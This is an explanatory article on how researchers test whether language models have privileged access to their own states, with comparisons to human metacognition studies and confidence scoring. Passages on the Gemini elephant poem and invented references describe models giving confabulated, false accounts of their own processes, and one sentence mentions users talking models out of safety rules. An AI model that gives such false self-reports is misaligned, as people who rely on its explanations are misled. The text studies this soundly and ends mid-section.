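# Measuring Privileged Self-Access in Language Models with Methods from Metacognition Research

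## What would show that a model knows its own states better than an outsider does?

Privileged self-access is a way of learning about one's own states that an outside observer with the same information does not have. Philosophers have long held that people have it. Researchers now look for it in large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because these models readily make statements about themselves, called self-reports. For example, a chatbot will tell its user how sure it is of an answer, why it chose that answer and what it would do in another situation.

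If a model's self-reports draw on privileged self-access, people can find out about its confidence or its reasons by asking it. Otherwise, another model that has read the same transcript could answer just as well. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results so far as mixed. One difficulty is that researchers have not agreed on what would count as success.

### How a language model produces text

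A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, it turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. These intermediate numbers are the model's hidden states. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The software around the model converts the logits into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation.

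Temperature is a setting of that draw. If $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of the token is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_k \exp(u_k/T)}$$

If three candidate tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, the most likely one has a probability of about 67% at a temperature of 1, 87% at 0.5 and 51% at 2. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token (*Do Language Models Mix?*, 2026). Text therefore tends to be predictable at low temperatures and to grow more varied as the temperature rises, and it can become garbled towards the top of the range.

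The temperature is applied only after the network has computed its scores for the next word, so the hidden states behind the first word do not depend on it. It can affect later hidden states only through the words already sampled.

A model's weights, the numbers its layers compute with, hold what it has learned. Developers set the weights by training the model to predict a vast amount of text. Finetuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples. Companies use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and experimenters use it to teach a model to answer questions about itself.

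### True self-reports that need no self-access

A model's self-report can be accurate even if the model never inspected its own architecture. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, simply because its developers trained it to. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about the statement "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI", since the name probably appeared in the finetuning data or the prompt.

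A model can also learn about its own state from the visible text. If a user has talked a model out of its safety rules, the model may notice from its strange earlier replies that something has gone wrong. Lindsey grants that this is useful, but anyone with the transcript could notice it too.

A model can also describe itself correctly by drawing on general knowledge of AI. For example, it can correctly say that it sometimes invents references because its training text contains many articles about language models that do. The same answer would be true of most other models. *Me, Myself, and π*, an ICLR 2026 paper, argues that current evaluations often fail to distinguish real self-knowledge from general world knowledge, or from a model writing out what it would do and then reading the result.

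Many self-reports are false. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps, including picturing the animals on the savanna and reading the poem aloud several times, which it has no means of doing. This is confabulation, a sincere but false account of one's own reasons, built from what seems plausible. Comșa and Shanahan think the model was most likely imitating the many human accounts of writing in its training data.

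### Hunger and the outside observer

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses hunger to explain privileged access. A person knows whether she is hungry without watching her own behaviour, while everyone else has to go by her face, her words or some physiological measurement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes privileged access more generally as being in a better position than anyone else to learn about one's own mental states. People can still be wrong about those states, as when they misread their own hunger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a condition that matters for machines, which is that a process does not count as introspection if it yields knowledge of other minds in much the same way as knowledge of one's own.

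For a language model this condition can become an experiment. The experimenter puts the same questions about a target model to the target itself and to outside observers, which may be people, other models or statistical classifiers, so long as they have no access to the target's hidden states. The quantity of interest is a subtraction:

self-advantage = score of the model's report about itself − score of the best outside observer on the same items

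One test is whether a model predicts its own choices more accurately than an outside observer given the same information. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made this kind of comparison famous in 1977 with human subjects. It corrects for whatever an outsider could have worked out anyway. If a model predicts its own choices correctly 70% of the time and another model also predicts them correctly 70% of the time, the self-advantage is zero. The observer should be the best available, because a weak one can make any model look self-aware.

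A self-advantage of zero still needs interpreting. Suppose each question has two possible answers, so that guessing scores 50%. If target and observer both score 50%, neither could do the task. The state in question may never reach the part of the network that produces the report, or the question may be a bad one. The result shows that these self-reports are worthless, but very little about whether the target has better access to its own states than the observer does.

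If the target's self-reports and the observer's answers both score 95%, public information is enough for these items. The target might also have a private source of information, but the test would hardly show it, because there are only five points left to gain.

*Masked by Consensus* (2026) found a related tie in practice. It tested whether a model's own internal representations predict the correctness of its answers better than peer models' representations do. On ordinary test items they did not, and the paper suggests this is because the models mostly agree about which answers are right, so a peer makes a good stand-in. On items where the models' predictions conflicted, the model's own representations had an advantage for factual questions but not for mathematics. Averaging over all the items had hidden this advantage. Experimenters therefore need to publish both scores along with the difference,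 and to include items on which a good observer can be wrong.

### What the rival definitions admit

Most of the literature uses the word "introspection" for what a successful model would be doing, but the term has at least four definitions.

The most permissive definition comes from Comșa and Shanahan, who call their own account "lightweight". They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The report about the elephant poem fails this test because nothing suggests that the six steps it describes caused it. The definition deliberately does not require the causal path to be private, or even to stay inside the model, because some philosophers hold that people also learn about their own minds by using the methods they use to understand others.

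Binder and colleagues count a fact as known by introspection only if it cannot be derived from the model's training data. More precisely, a model M1 knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not. "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" does not qualify, since many models can work it out. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" does not qualify if M1 has received a lot of negative feedback on such problems, because M2 could draw the same conclusion from that feedback. Without such feedback, it might qualify.

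This definition is hard to apply exactly, because in practice nobody gives one model all of another's training data. Binder and colleagues instead gave M2 examples of M1's behaviour, assuming these would be roughly as useful. Lindsey finds the definition too weak because it does not exclude what a model can infer by reading its own output. He also objects that it concerns facts about behaviour ("in situation X I would answer Y"), whereas introspection should concern current internal states. He prefers terms such as "self-modeling" for knowledge of one's own behaviour.

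*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues against the lightweight account of introspection with a thermometer example. An experimenter takes a sleeping subject's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She reads it and correctly says that she has a fever. This satisfies the lightweight definition, because an internal state has caused an accurate report. But nobody would call it introspection, since anyone in the room could have read the thermometer.

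Song and colleagues instead require a process that gives information about the model's internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is open to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. Without the limit on computation, no model could have privileged self-access, because an outsider with a copy of its weights and hidden states and unlimited time could recompute everything the model computes. A model qualifies under this definition if it can report, with little computation, something that an outsider could extract only with a computationally intensive probe (a small classifier trained to read a property from hidden states). The limit applies to computation, not to money or hardware, and Song and colleagues would allow an exception for trivially low-level states, such as the value of one neuron read through a shortcut.

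Aoki and colleagues say a model has "strict privileged access" to a quantity if the model can recover it because its internal states encode it, but an observer cannot reliably recover it from the input and output texts alone. This definition is strict about which quantities qualify, since it excludes any that can be inferred from the prompt. It is also lenient, because the observer cannot probe the model's internal states, even with a probe that takes little compute.

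Applied to three cases, the definitions come apart like this:

| Definition | "I am a transformer", learned in training | Temperature guessed from one's own sentence | Own answer predicted without writing it out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | No | Yes, if correct | Yes, if whatever would produce the answer also drives the prediction |
| Binder and colleagues | No | Yes, by the letter | Yes, if a stronger model with the same data fails |
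| Song and colleagues | No | No | Only if no outsider gets there as reliably and as cheaply |
| Aoki and colleagues | No | No | Yes, if the text does not give the answer away |

The odd-looking entry for Binder and colleagues in the middle column follows from the wording. M2 receives the same question as M1 but not the sentence M1 then wrote, so it has no basis for judging M1's temperature. This gap does no harm in their own experiments, because they do not let the model write out any reasoning before it answers.

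The last column raises a harder question, which is whether the outsider may run the target model. If it may, the easiest way to learn what the target would answer is to ask it the original question, and it is hard to see how a self-prediction could beat that. Belinda Li, a researcher at MIT, accepts this consequence in *Introspective Interpretability*. Li gives the outsider, a second model, equal resources and access to the target's inputs and outputs, so that a model cannot earn credit by simulating itself and commenting on the result. Song and colleagues similarly argue against counting temperature reports as privileged self-access, since a third party could also prompt the model and judge the text. Yet they cite the self-prediction results of Binder and colleagues as evidence of privileged self-access, which makes sense only if the outsider in that case may not run the target. These definitions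 differ mainly in how well-equipped the outsider should be, and unless researchers specify this for an experiment, readers cannot tell what the model's self-advantage is measured against.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) combines the conditions, requiring both the causal link and information that third parties lack. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) consider privileged access necessary but not sufficient. They also require a second-order representation, which is an internal state that represents something about another internal state of the same system.

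Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, raises a philosophical objection to the whole enterprise, arguing that no self-report by a current language model counts as introspection, however accurate it is. On this view, introspection takes time and needs a subject who persists through it, whereas a chatbot has only a written record of the conversation, which the software feeds back in at every step. A person who feels hungry also cannot sensibly wonder whether the hunger is somebody else's, but a model that judges a sampling temperature from a piece of text could be judging another model's. Zakharova adds that monitoring one's own states and acting on them is not enough for introspection, since networked thermostats would then qualify.

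Much of this is about terminology. A self-advantage, if there is one, is a difference between two scores, and it would be just as useful to someone who thinks there is no subject behind it. But the point about misidentification does matter for experiments. *Missing the Subject* proposes a follow-up study on whether models judge their own output better than other models' output, a comparison that Song and colleagues ran.

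### The temperature studies

Comșa and Shanahan first used temperature as an illustration. They wanted a self-report that could not be an imitation of human ones, and people have nothing like temperature. The setting can also change from one conversation to the next, so a model cannot have memorised it. They used Gemini Pro 1.0, which accepts temperatures from 0 to 2, and took 0.5 as low and 1.5 as high.

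When asked directly to estimate its sampling temperature, the model mostly denied having one. When told that it was a language model and did have one, it answered correctly in the low-temperature example and rambled without answering in the high-temperature one. In the prompt that worked, the model had to write a short sentence about elephants, then a paragraph reflecting on that sentence, and finally the single word HIGH or LOW. At low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered LOW. At high temperature, it wrote about relentless hordes stampeding across flood plains, remarked on the unconventional imagery, and answered HIGH.

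The temperature shapes the style of the sentence, the model reasons about the style, and that reasoning leads to the verdict. Every step after the first is visible in the text. Comșa and Shanahan said that they had not measured accuracy and that the answers were not always right. They also noted that any model could take over another model's conversation history and continue as if the history were its own. To reduce this concern, they kept the sentence and the verdict within a single response.

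Song and colleagues tested the idea in June 2025. The Gemini models from the original study were no longer available, so they used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They varied the original elephant prompt, asking for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence, with elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*) as the subject. They ran each of the nine prompts three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, for a total of 567 responses per model.

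The adjective almost entirely determined the verdicts, though it should have made little difference if they followed the temperature. All four models almost always answered HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. The subject of the sentence had a smaller effect, with three of the four answering HIGH more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants. The models were rating how wild the sentence was. Temperature may still affect the verdict, but a one-word change in the prompt can mask that effect.

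Their second study added the outside observers. It used only the sentences from the two ends of the scale, at temperatures up to 0.5 and from 1.5 upwards, and compared three ways of judging them:

- In self-reflection, the model that wrote the sentence judged its own temperature in the same response.
- In within-model prediction, the same model received the sentence as a piece of text by some language model, together with a description of the prompt, and judged the temperature.
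- In across-model prediction, a different model did so with the same information.

Models were no better than chance at identifying the temperature, both in self-reflection and in prediction. Self-reflection was no more accurate than prediction by other models, and models did no better on their own sentences than on those of others, so the self-advantage was about zero. Aoki and colleagues write in their account of the study that an outside model can infer the temperature from the prompt and text, but the accuracy scores don't support this, since outside models also did no better than chance.

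The result refutes the claim that a model shows self-knowledge by correctly naming its temperature in a few examples. It is much weaker evidence that models lack privileged self-access, because of the study's design.

The adjectives that made the first study so effective lower the scores in the second. Half of the second study's temperatures were low and half were high, so a model that always answers HIGH to crazy sentences and LOW to factual ones is right on half of each. Such a model can show skill only on the prompts without an adjective, which are a third of the total. A judge with 80% accuracy on those prompts would score 60% overall, and a self-advantage of 15 points on them would shrink to 5 points overall.

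The self-reflecting models were also at a disadvantage. They wrote their reflections and verdicts at the temperature being tested, which went up to 2, while the predicting models all ran at temperature 0. Random sampling can garble a verdict just as it can garble the sentence being judged. Comparing within-model with across-model prediction is fairer because every judge ran at temperature 0, and that comparison showed no advantage for within-model prediction either.

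Temperature is also a peculiar thing to ask about, since it acts outside the network. A private route to it does exist in principle. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) derives the best estimate of a text's temperature from the logits at each step and the tokens that the software actually drew:

$$\sum_t u_{t,w_t} = \sum_t \sum_k p_{t,k}\,u_{t,k}$$

Here $u_{t,k}$ is the logit of token $k$ at step $t$, $p_{t,k}$ is its probability at temperature $T$, and $w_t$ is the token drawn. The left side is the sum of the logits of the tokens drawn, and the right side is the expected sum at that temperature. The estimate is the temperature at which the two sums are equal. A text full of words to which the model gave low probability was probably generated at a high temperature. The model that wrote the text computed those logits, so it could in theory estimate the temperature better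 than a different model, whose logits would differ. But a short sentence contains only a dozen or so draws, and developers do not train models to make this calculation. The models' failure to find their own temperature this way is weak evidence about states that a network computes with all the time, such as its leaning towards one answer over another.

Song and colleagues claim no more than this, and they leave open that larger or better models might succeed. The four models they tested are now well behind the best available. The version they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 has the same abstract as the 2025 preprint, including the definition and the conclusion that the models can appear to introspect in the lightweight sense while failing to in the sense that requires privileged self-access.

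## Do people explain their own behaviour better than observers can?

Psychologists have been comparing self-reports with observers' guesses for about fifty years. In the best-known comparison, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), people explained why they had done something, and observers who knew only a description of the situation gave much the same explanations. Both were usually wrong. Later studies have found tasks on which people do better than observers, though what this shows depends on who the observers were and what they knew.

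### Stockings and detergent

Nisbett and Wilson ran two of their studies in shops, presented as consumer surveys, in which passers-by chose the best-quality item from four articles of clothing. In one study 378 people judged nightgowns, and in the other 52 people judged nylon stockings. They tended to choose the item furthest to the right. All four pairs of stockings were identical, yet people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether it might have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it, and many looked worried by the question.

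They planned the word-pair study more carefully. In it, 81 male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs, some chosen to prompt particular answers later. For example, the researchers expected "ocean-moon" to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight prompts worked, on average doubling the frequency of the target answer from 10% to 20%. The students explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs.

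When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect. To check these reports, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the number whom the pair had really influenced, which they estimated by comparing students who had memorised the pair with students who had not. Accurate reports would give a ratio of about 100%. The eight ratios ranged from 0 to 244%, so for some words no student reported a real influence, and for others far more students reported one than the pair had affected.

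Still, a student who said "my mother uses Tide" may have been right. If 20% of the students with the prompt and 10% of those without it gave the target answer, about half of the prompted students who gave it would have done so anyway, but we can't tell from the study which ones.

### What the observers guessed

The word-pair study, unlike the stockings study, included observers. Nisbett and Wilson described the study to people who had not taken part and asked them how likely each word pair was to affect each answer. The observers' guesses correlated positively with the subjects' reports, but both the guesses and the reports correlated slightly negatively with the real effects.

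The same thing happened when 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who read the description said it had increased the impact. Students whose copies lacked it predicted much the same effect. Bibb Latané and John Darley had already found a similar match in experiments on emergencies, where people were less likely to help when other witnesses were present. The subjects insisted that the other witnesses had not influenced them, and observers who heard about the experiments agreed.

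Nisbett and Wilson concluded that subjects and observers were using the same causal theories, meaning shared beliefs about what kinds of things cause what kinds of responses. Suppose a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. On their account, he asked himself why people enjoy parties, and perhaps checked that nobody he strongly dislikes was there, rather than examining what caused his enjoyment. A stranger could give the same answer without that check. Since such theories are often correct, a correct explanation is not in itself evidence of privileged self-access.

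Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a job application. Female subjects read a long file on a woman who wanted to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details: whether the file called her attractive, whether she had superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee at her interview, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the subject expected to meet her. The subjects rated her on four qualities and then said how each detail had affected each rating. The observers, who never saw a file, answered general questions, such as how physical attractiveness would influence how much they liked someone.

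| Judgement | Correlation of subjects' reports with real effects | Correlation of subjects' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The observers' guesses correlated 0.98 with the real effects on judgements of intelligence, and the observers did about as badly as the subjects on the other three judgements. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter criterion for awareness, under which a subject's report must be correct and also more accurate than the reports of observers given a general description of the situation. This essentially requires a positive self-advantage.

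The high agreement on intelligence is weak evidence that subjects and observers share theories. Two sets of answers that correlate 0.94 and 0.98 with the truth must correlate at least 0.85 with each other, however people arrived at them. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects on similar grounds that the resemblance between subjects and observers is a confounded measure of whether subjects have access to their reasons. The other three judgements are better evidence, because both groups were wrong in the same way when they could have been wrong in many different ways.

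However, each correlation compares averages for only five details. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.14 over five points has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.85 to 0.91. The experiment is good evidence that subjects and observers thought alike, but much weaker evidence that subjects knew nothing about their own reasons.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the subjects' reports. They also acknowledged that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

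### Explaining a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individuals giving a false reason. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the fifteen trials, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

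Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting everything they said in interviews afterwards, they detected at most 26%. The similarity of the two faces made no difference. Even with dissimilar faces and as much time as they liked, participants caught no more than 27% on the spot. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed such a swap if someone had tried it on them.

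Independent raters found the explanations for swapped photographs as detailed, emotional and certain as those for real choices. Some participants cited a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. This cannot have been their reason, so it is a clear case of confabulation. Others must have remembered something of their original choice, because they described that face instead, for example by mentioning a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn.

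Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, did the same with jam and tea. Participants tasted or smelled two varieties and chose one, then explained their choice while sampling the variety they had rejected. They detected no more than a third of these swaps overall. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half of them.

These experiments show that people can explain a choice they never made as fluently as one they did. It is less clear whether they also invent their reasons for ordinary choices. A participant who has forgotten which face she picked can't consult her original reason, so she may just describe the picture in her hand. Johansson and colleagues mention the radical reading, on which confabulation is the norm and truthful reports must be proved, but they do not claim to have established it. They also have no doubt that most participants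 would have spotted the swaps if they had been asked to look for them. The experiments provide little evidence about self-advantage, because nobody asked outside observers to guess the participants' reasons.

### Objections from other psychologists

Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that nothing could refute Nisbett and Wilson's claim, because a wrong report could be taken to show that people had no access to their reasons, and a correct one could be attributed to a good theory. Comparing subjects with observers partly answers this objection, since it would have counted against the claim if subjects had clearly outdone observers.

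Smith and Miller also asked what exactly people were supposed to lack access to. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people have a lot of private knowledge. They thought people know their current sensations and what they are attending to, and know their emotions and plans better than an observer does. In their view, people lack access to the process that leads from a stimulus to a response. An acquaintance of theirs said he had remembered his mother's maiden name by first thinking of his uncle's surname, which was the same. He was reporting an intermediate result and did not explain how his uncle's name had come to mind.

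People can know their current mental state without knowing that it has changed. In an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, students wrote essays against their own opinions and shifted towards the position they had defended. When asked to recall their opinion from a week earlier, they gave their new one.

The distinction between content and process is hard to define, though. *In Search of Introspection* (MacCoun, 1983) recounts Smith and Miller's suspicion that an accurate report would always count as a report of content, and an inaccurate one as a failure to report process. Another critic, Peter White, pointed out that any process can be divided into smaller ones indefinitely. In 1980 Nisbett and Lee Ross settled on the narrower question of whether a person knows that a particular response depended on a particular stimulus. This version is testable, and it is the one that researchers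 can put to a language model, by changing part of a prompt and checking whether the model's explanation mentions what changed its answer.

Smith and Miller's statistical objection was more damaging. Nisbett and Bellows had averaged over all their subjects before comparing reports with effects, which hides any knowledge people have of their own peculiarities. Smith and Miller reanalysed the data, comparing each subject's reports with her own ratings, and found small but significant correlations. Subjects who said that a detail had influenced them tended to give above-average ratings. The observers could not have known which subjects these were, because they were guessing about people in general.

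Nihm, in *Self-reports on mental processes*, and several others criticised the design because each of Updike's readers saw only one version of the scene. Even the researchers had to compare groups of readers to find out whether the crib mattered, and no single reader could do that. Nisbett and Ross replied that ordinary life also gives people only one version of events, and that subjects who see several versions can work out what influenced them by watching their own responses, as an observer would.

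K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, whose 1980 model MacCoun summarises, were more interested in when reports are reliable. Information that someone is currently processing is held in short-term memory, which has little room and keeps it only briefly. People who think aloud can report this information directly, though putting a texture or an image into words takes extra work. Afterwards, they can report only what reached long-term memory. This account would explain why shoppers failed to report the effect of position, which had probably never entered their thoughts.

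Attempts to show that fresher memories give better explanations have had little success. White had subjects rate how much they liked 32 fictitious people and then explain their ratings, either immediately or a week later. MacCoun reports that immediate explanations were more accurate for three of the five traits. But *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalysed White's data and found no evidence that memory of the process had helped. A new experiment with 51 students did not support White either. In MacCoun's own study, subjects judged 32 described people while thinking aloud, with instructions to pay close attention, or with no special instructions. Their explanations were more accurate than chance, but accuracy did not differ significantly between conditions.

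### Tasks on which people beat observers

According to MacCoun, self-reports first clearly outperformed observers' reports in 1981, when Peter Wright and Peter Rip asked 140 high-school students and their parents to rank 32 imaginary colleges. Each family member then rated how desirable the colleges' features were, first for themselves and then as they thought the other two would. The self-reports were significantly more accurate than the relatives' predictions. These observers had done the same task and had known the person for years, so they were much better equipped than observers given only a one-line description.

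Studies of mood found no such advantage. Women in a study by Weiss and Brown recorded their mood every day for two months, along with the weather, the day of the week and other possible influences. At the end they said how much each had affected their mood. Their answers differed greatly from the weights estimated by a statistical analysis of their records, and were almost identical to observers' answers. MacCoun saw no ready explanation for the contrast with the college study. Perhaps people compare features deliberately when they rank colleges, but don't decide how much the weather should affect their mood.

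In 2010, Simine Vazire checked personality judgements against behavioural tests and found a similar unevenness. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and related traits, but their friends were the best judges of their intelligence. For traits related to extraversion, which are easy to see, strangers did as well as friends or the people themselves. Vazire's explanation is that people judge themselves better than others do when a trait is hard to observe, but worse when it is flattering to have.

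In *Metacognition and mindreading*, Koriat and Ackerman (2010) examined which cues people use to judge themselves and others. Twenty of their 40 students began by learning pairs of words at their own pace and estimating their chance of recalling each pair, a kind of confidence rating. Their estimates averaged 75% for pairs they had studied briefly and 54% for pairs they had studied for a long time. The lower estimates for the longer-studied pairs were sensible, since the students later recalled 72% of those pairs and 83% of the briefly studied ones.

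The other 20 began by watching a video of someone else learning, in which each pair took either five or ten seconds. They estimated her chances at 58% for the short pairs and 53% for the long ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. But the first 20, who watched the video after doing the learning task themselves, estimated 70% for the short pairs and 53% for the long ones.

The new observers could see how long the woman spent on each pair, but they lacked the idea that slow learning is a bad sign, which people picked up by doing the task. Yet when Koriat and Ackerman asked the learners how they had judged their own chances of recall, nearly all cited how closely the two words were related. In a second experiment with randomly paired words, learners still gave lower estimates after longer study, although study time no longer predicted what they would recall. Neither experiment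 measured whether people judged themselves more accurately than observers could, because the experimenters had set the times in the video at random.

Nisbett and Wilson suggested comparing a stockbroker's account of how he weighs a company's growth or earnings with his account of how a neighbouring stockbroker does. They expected the two accounts to be about equally accurate. The most thorough direct comparison, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), tested something close to this with several hundred people from the general US population. Each person made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, that differed on nine attributes such as size or plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. Morris and colleagues fitted mathematical models of choice to each person's decisions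 and compared the fitted weights with the reported ones.

The average correlation between the two was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these people were excluded. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, whose predictions averaged 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

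Each observer saw all of one person's choices and earned a bonus for accuracy. The observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which were 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the choosers' own. The choosers were also better at reporting their method, such as whether they had used a shortcut like looking at only one attribute. Observers who resembled the chooser in traits such as age and background did no better than other observers. This is evidence against an explanation Morris and colleagues considered, that people simply have better theories about people like themselves.

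This is good evidence that people know something about their choices that other people cannot easily infer, but it does not show an advantage over the best possible observer. Morris and colleagues took the true weights from a model fitted to the choices, so anyone who ran the same model on the same choices would score perfectly. Part of the advantage may also come from remembering a conscious rule ("I'll take the biggest kitchen"), which Nisbett and Wilson would have counted as knowledge of content. The experimenters had also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose.

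People may be less aware of what drives their everyday choices. Farber (2026), a student thesis, reports that 471 people had limited awareness of what drove their food choices. But each person made only 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes, so some of this apparent lack of awareness could be measurement error.

### Carruthers on reading one's own mind

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in 2009 that people know their own minds by applying to themselves the ability they use to understand others, which psychologists call mindreading. Similarly, Bem had earlier proposed that people infer their inner states from their own behaviour and its context. As Koriat and Ackerman point out, Carruthers allows that people have more evidence about themselves than about others, including visual imagery and inner speech, so his view is compatible with a self-advantage. Someone who has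 been picturing a beach all morning has evidence of wanting a holiday that her colleagues lack, even if she interprets it just as they would.

Simulation theory holds that people understand others by imagining themselves in their place. An experiment by Colleen Kelley and Larry Jacoby fits this idea. Their participants could predict quite well how hard an anagram would be for other people, but did much worse if they saw the solution alongside it. Knowing the solution presumably kept them from finding out how hard the anagram was for them.

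Koriat and Ackerman take their results as evidence that learners and observers use different processes, since observers at first ignored a cue that learners relied on. Carruthers could answer that learners feel the effort of learning, and that this feeling is more evidence for the same process to interpret. To decide between these views, an experimenter would have to give an observer everything that passes through the subject's mind, which is impossible with people. It is partly possible with a language model, because an observer can read all of its written reasoning. If the model's advantage over the observer disappeared when the observer read that reasoning, the model would have been interpreting evidence that was available to others.

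### What a fair comparison needs

An experiment needs a measure of what influenced people's behaviour that does not depend on anyone's report. Nisbett and Wilson changed one detail for a random half of their subjects, which gives a trustworthy estimate of the detail's average effect but little information about its effect on any one person. Fitting a model to each person's choices estimates how much weight that person gave each factor, but a statistical observer that has the same choices can fit the same model and score perfectly. One remedy is to hold out some choices and score everyone, including the statistical observer, on how well their reported weights predict those choices.

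Observers should have the same information and task experience as the subjects. Nisbett and Bellows's subjects only tied with observers who had never seen the file, which counts against privileged self-access. But beating those observers would have been weak evidence for it, because the subjects had more information. Koriat and Ackerman's study shows that observers can have all the relevant information and still miss its significance until they have done the task themselves. Observers should therefore practise the task first, so that any advantage the subjects have isn't just due to familiarity with it.

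Finally, the questions must not be so easy or so hard that people and their observers score the same. In Nisbett and Bellows's study, everybody was nearly perfect on one judgement and failed on the other three. Experimenters can avoid this by testing questions on a separate group and keeping those that observers answer with moderate success. Observers in the study by Morris and colleagues had moderate success, so the people they were judging could have done clearly better or clearly worse.

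## How is confidence scored as self-knowledge, and does the method carry over to language models?

A confidence rating is the easiest kind of self-report to check, because an experimenter can compare it with the right answer, whereas nobody can look up a shopper's true reason for choosing a pair of stockings. If someone says she is 90% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the experimenter can check whether she is right, and after a few hundred such questions can calculate how well her confidence matches her accuracy. Psychologists have refined this calculation over decades, and researchers now apply it to language models, which can rate thousands of their own answers on request.

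The method separates answering a question (the first-order, or type 1, task) from judging whether that answer is right (the second-order, or type 2, task). A high score on the second-order task means that a model's confidence contains information about whether its answers are right, but an outside observer might be able to get the same information.

### Calibration and sensitivity

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is possible to have either without the other. *Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023) gives the example of a weather forecaster who announces the average chance of rain every day. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless for telling rainy days from dry ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the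 metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes the opposite case, a person who gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. She is very overconfident, but anyone who noticed the pattern could identify all her mistakes.

Engineers mostly score language models on calibration. Their usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, shows how this measure can favour the model with less useful confidence ratings. Model A reports 90% confidence on every question and gets 90% right, so its calibration error is zero. Model B gets 80% right and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, so its calibration error is 0.16. Yet only model B's ratings help a user decide which answers to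 double-check.

The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), combines calibration and sensitivity. It equals the variance of the outcomes, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for sensitivity. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, imagine a subject who answers 60% of questions correctly and states 90% confidence in each right answer and 80% in each wrong one. Her Brier score is 0.262. If she had said 60% every time, she would have had a better score of 0.24 (lower is better), but her ratings would not have helped identify her mistakes.

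### Signal detection theory

To measure sensitivity separately from a person's tendency to give high or low confidence ratings, psychologists use a method from signal detection theory, which they developed to study how people detect faint sights and sounds.

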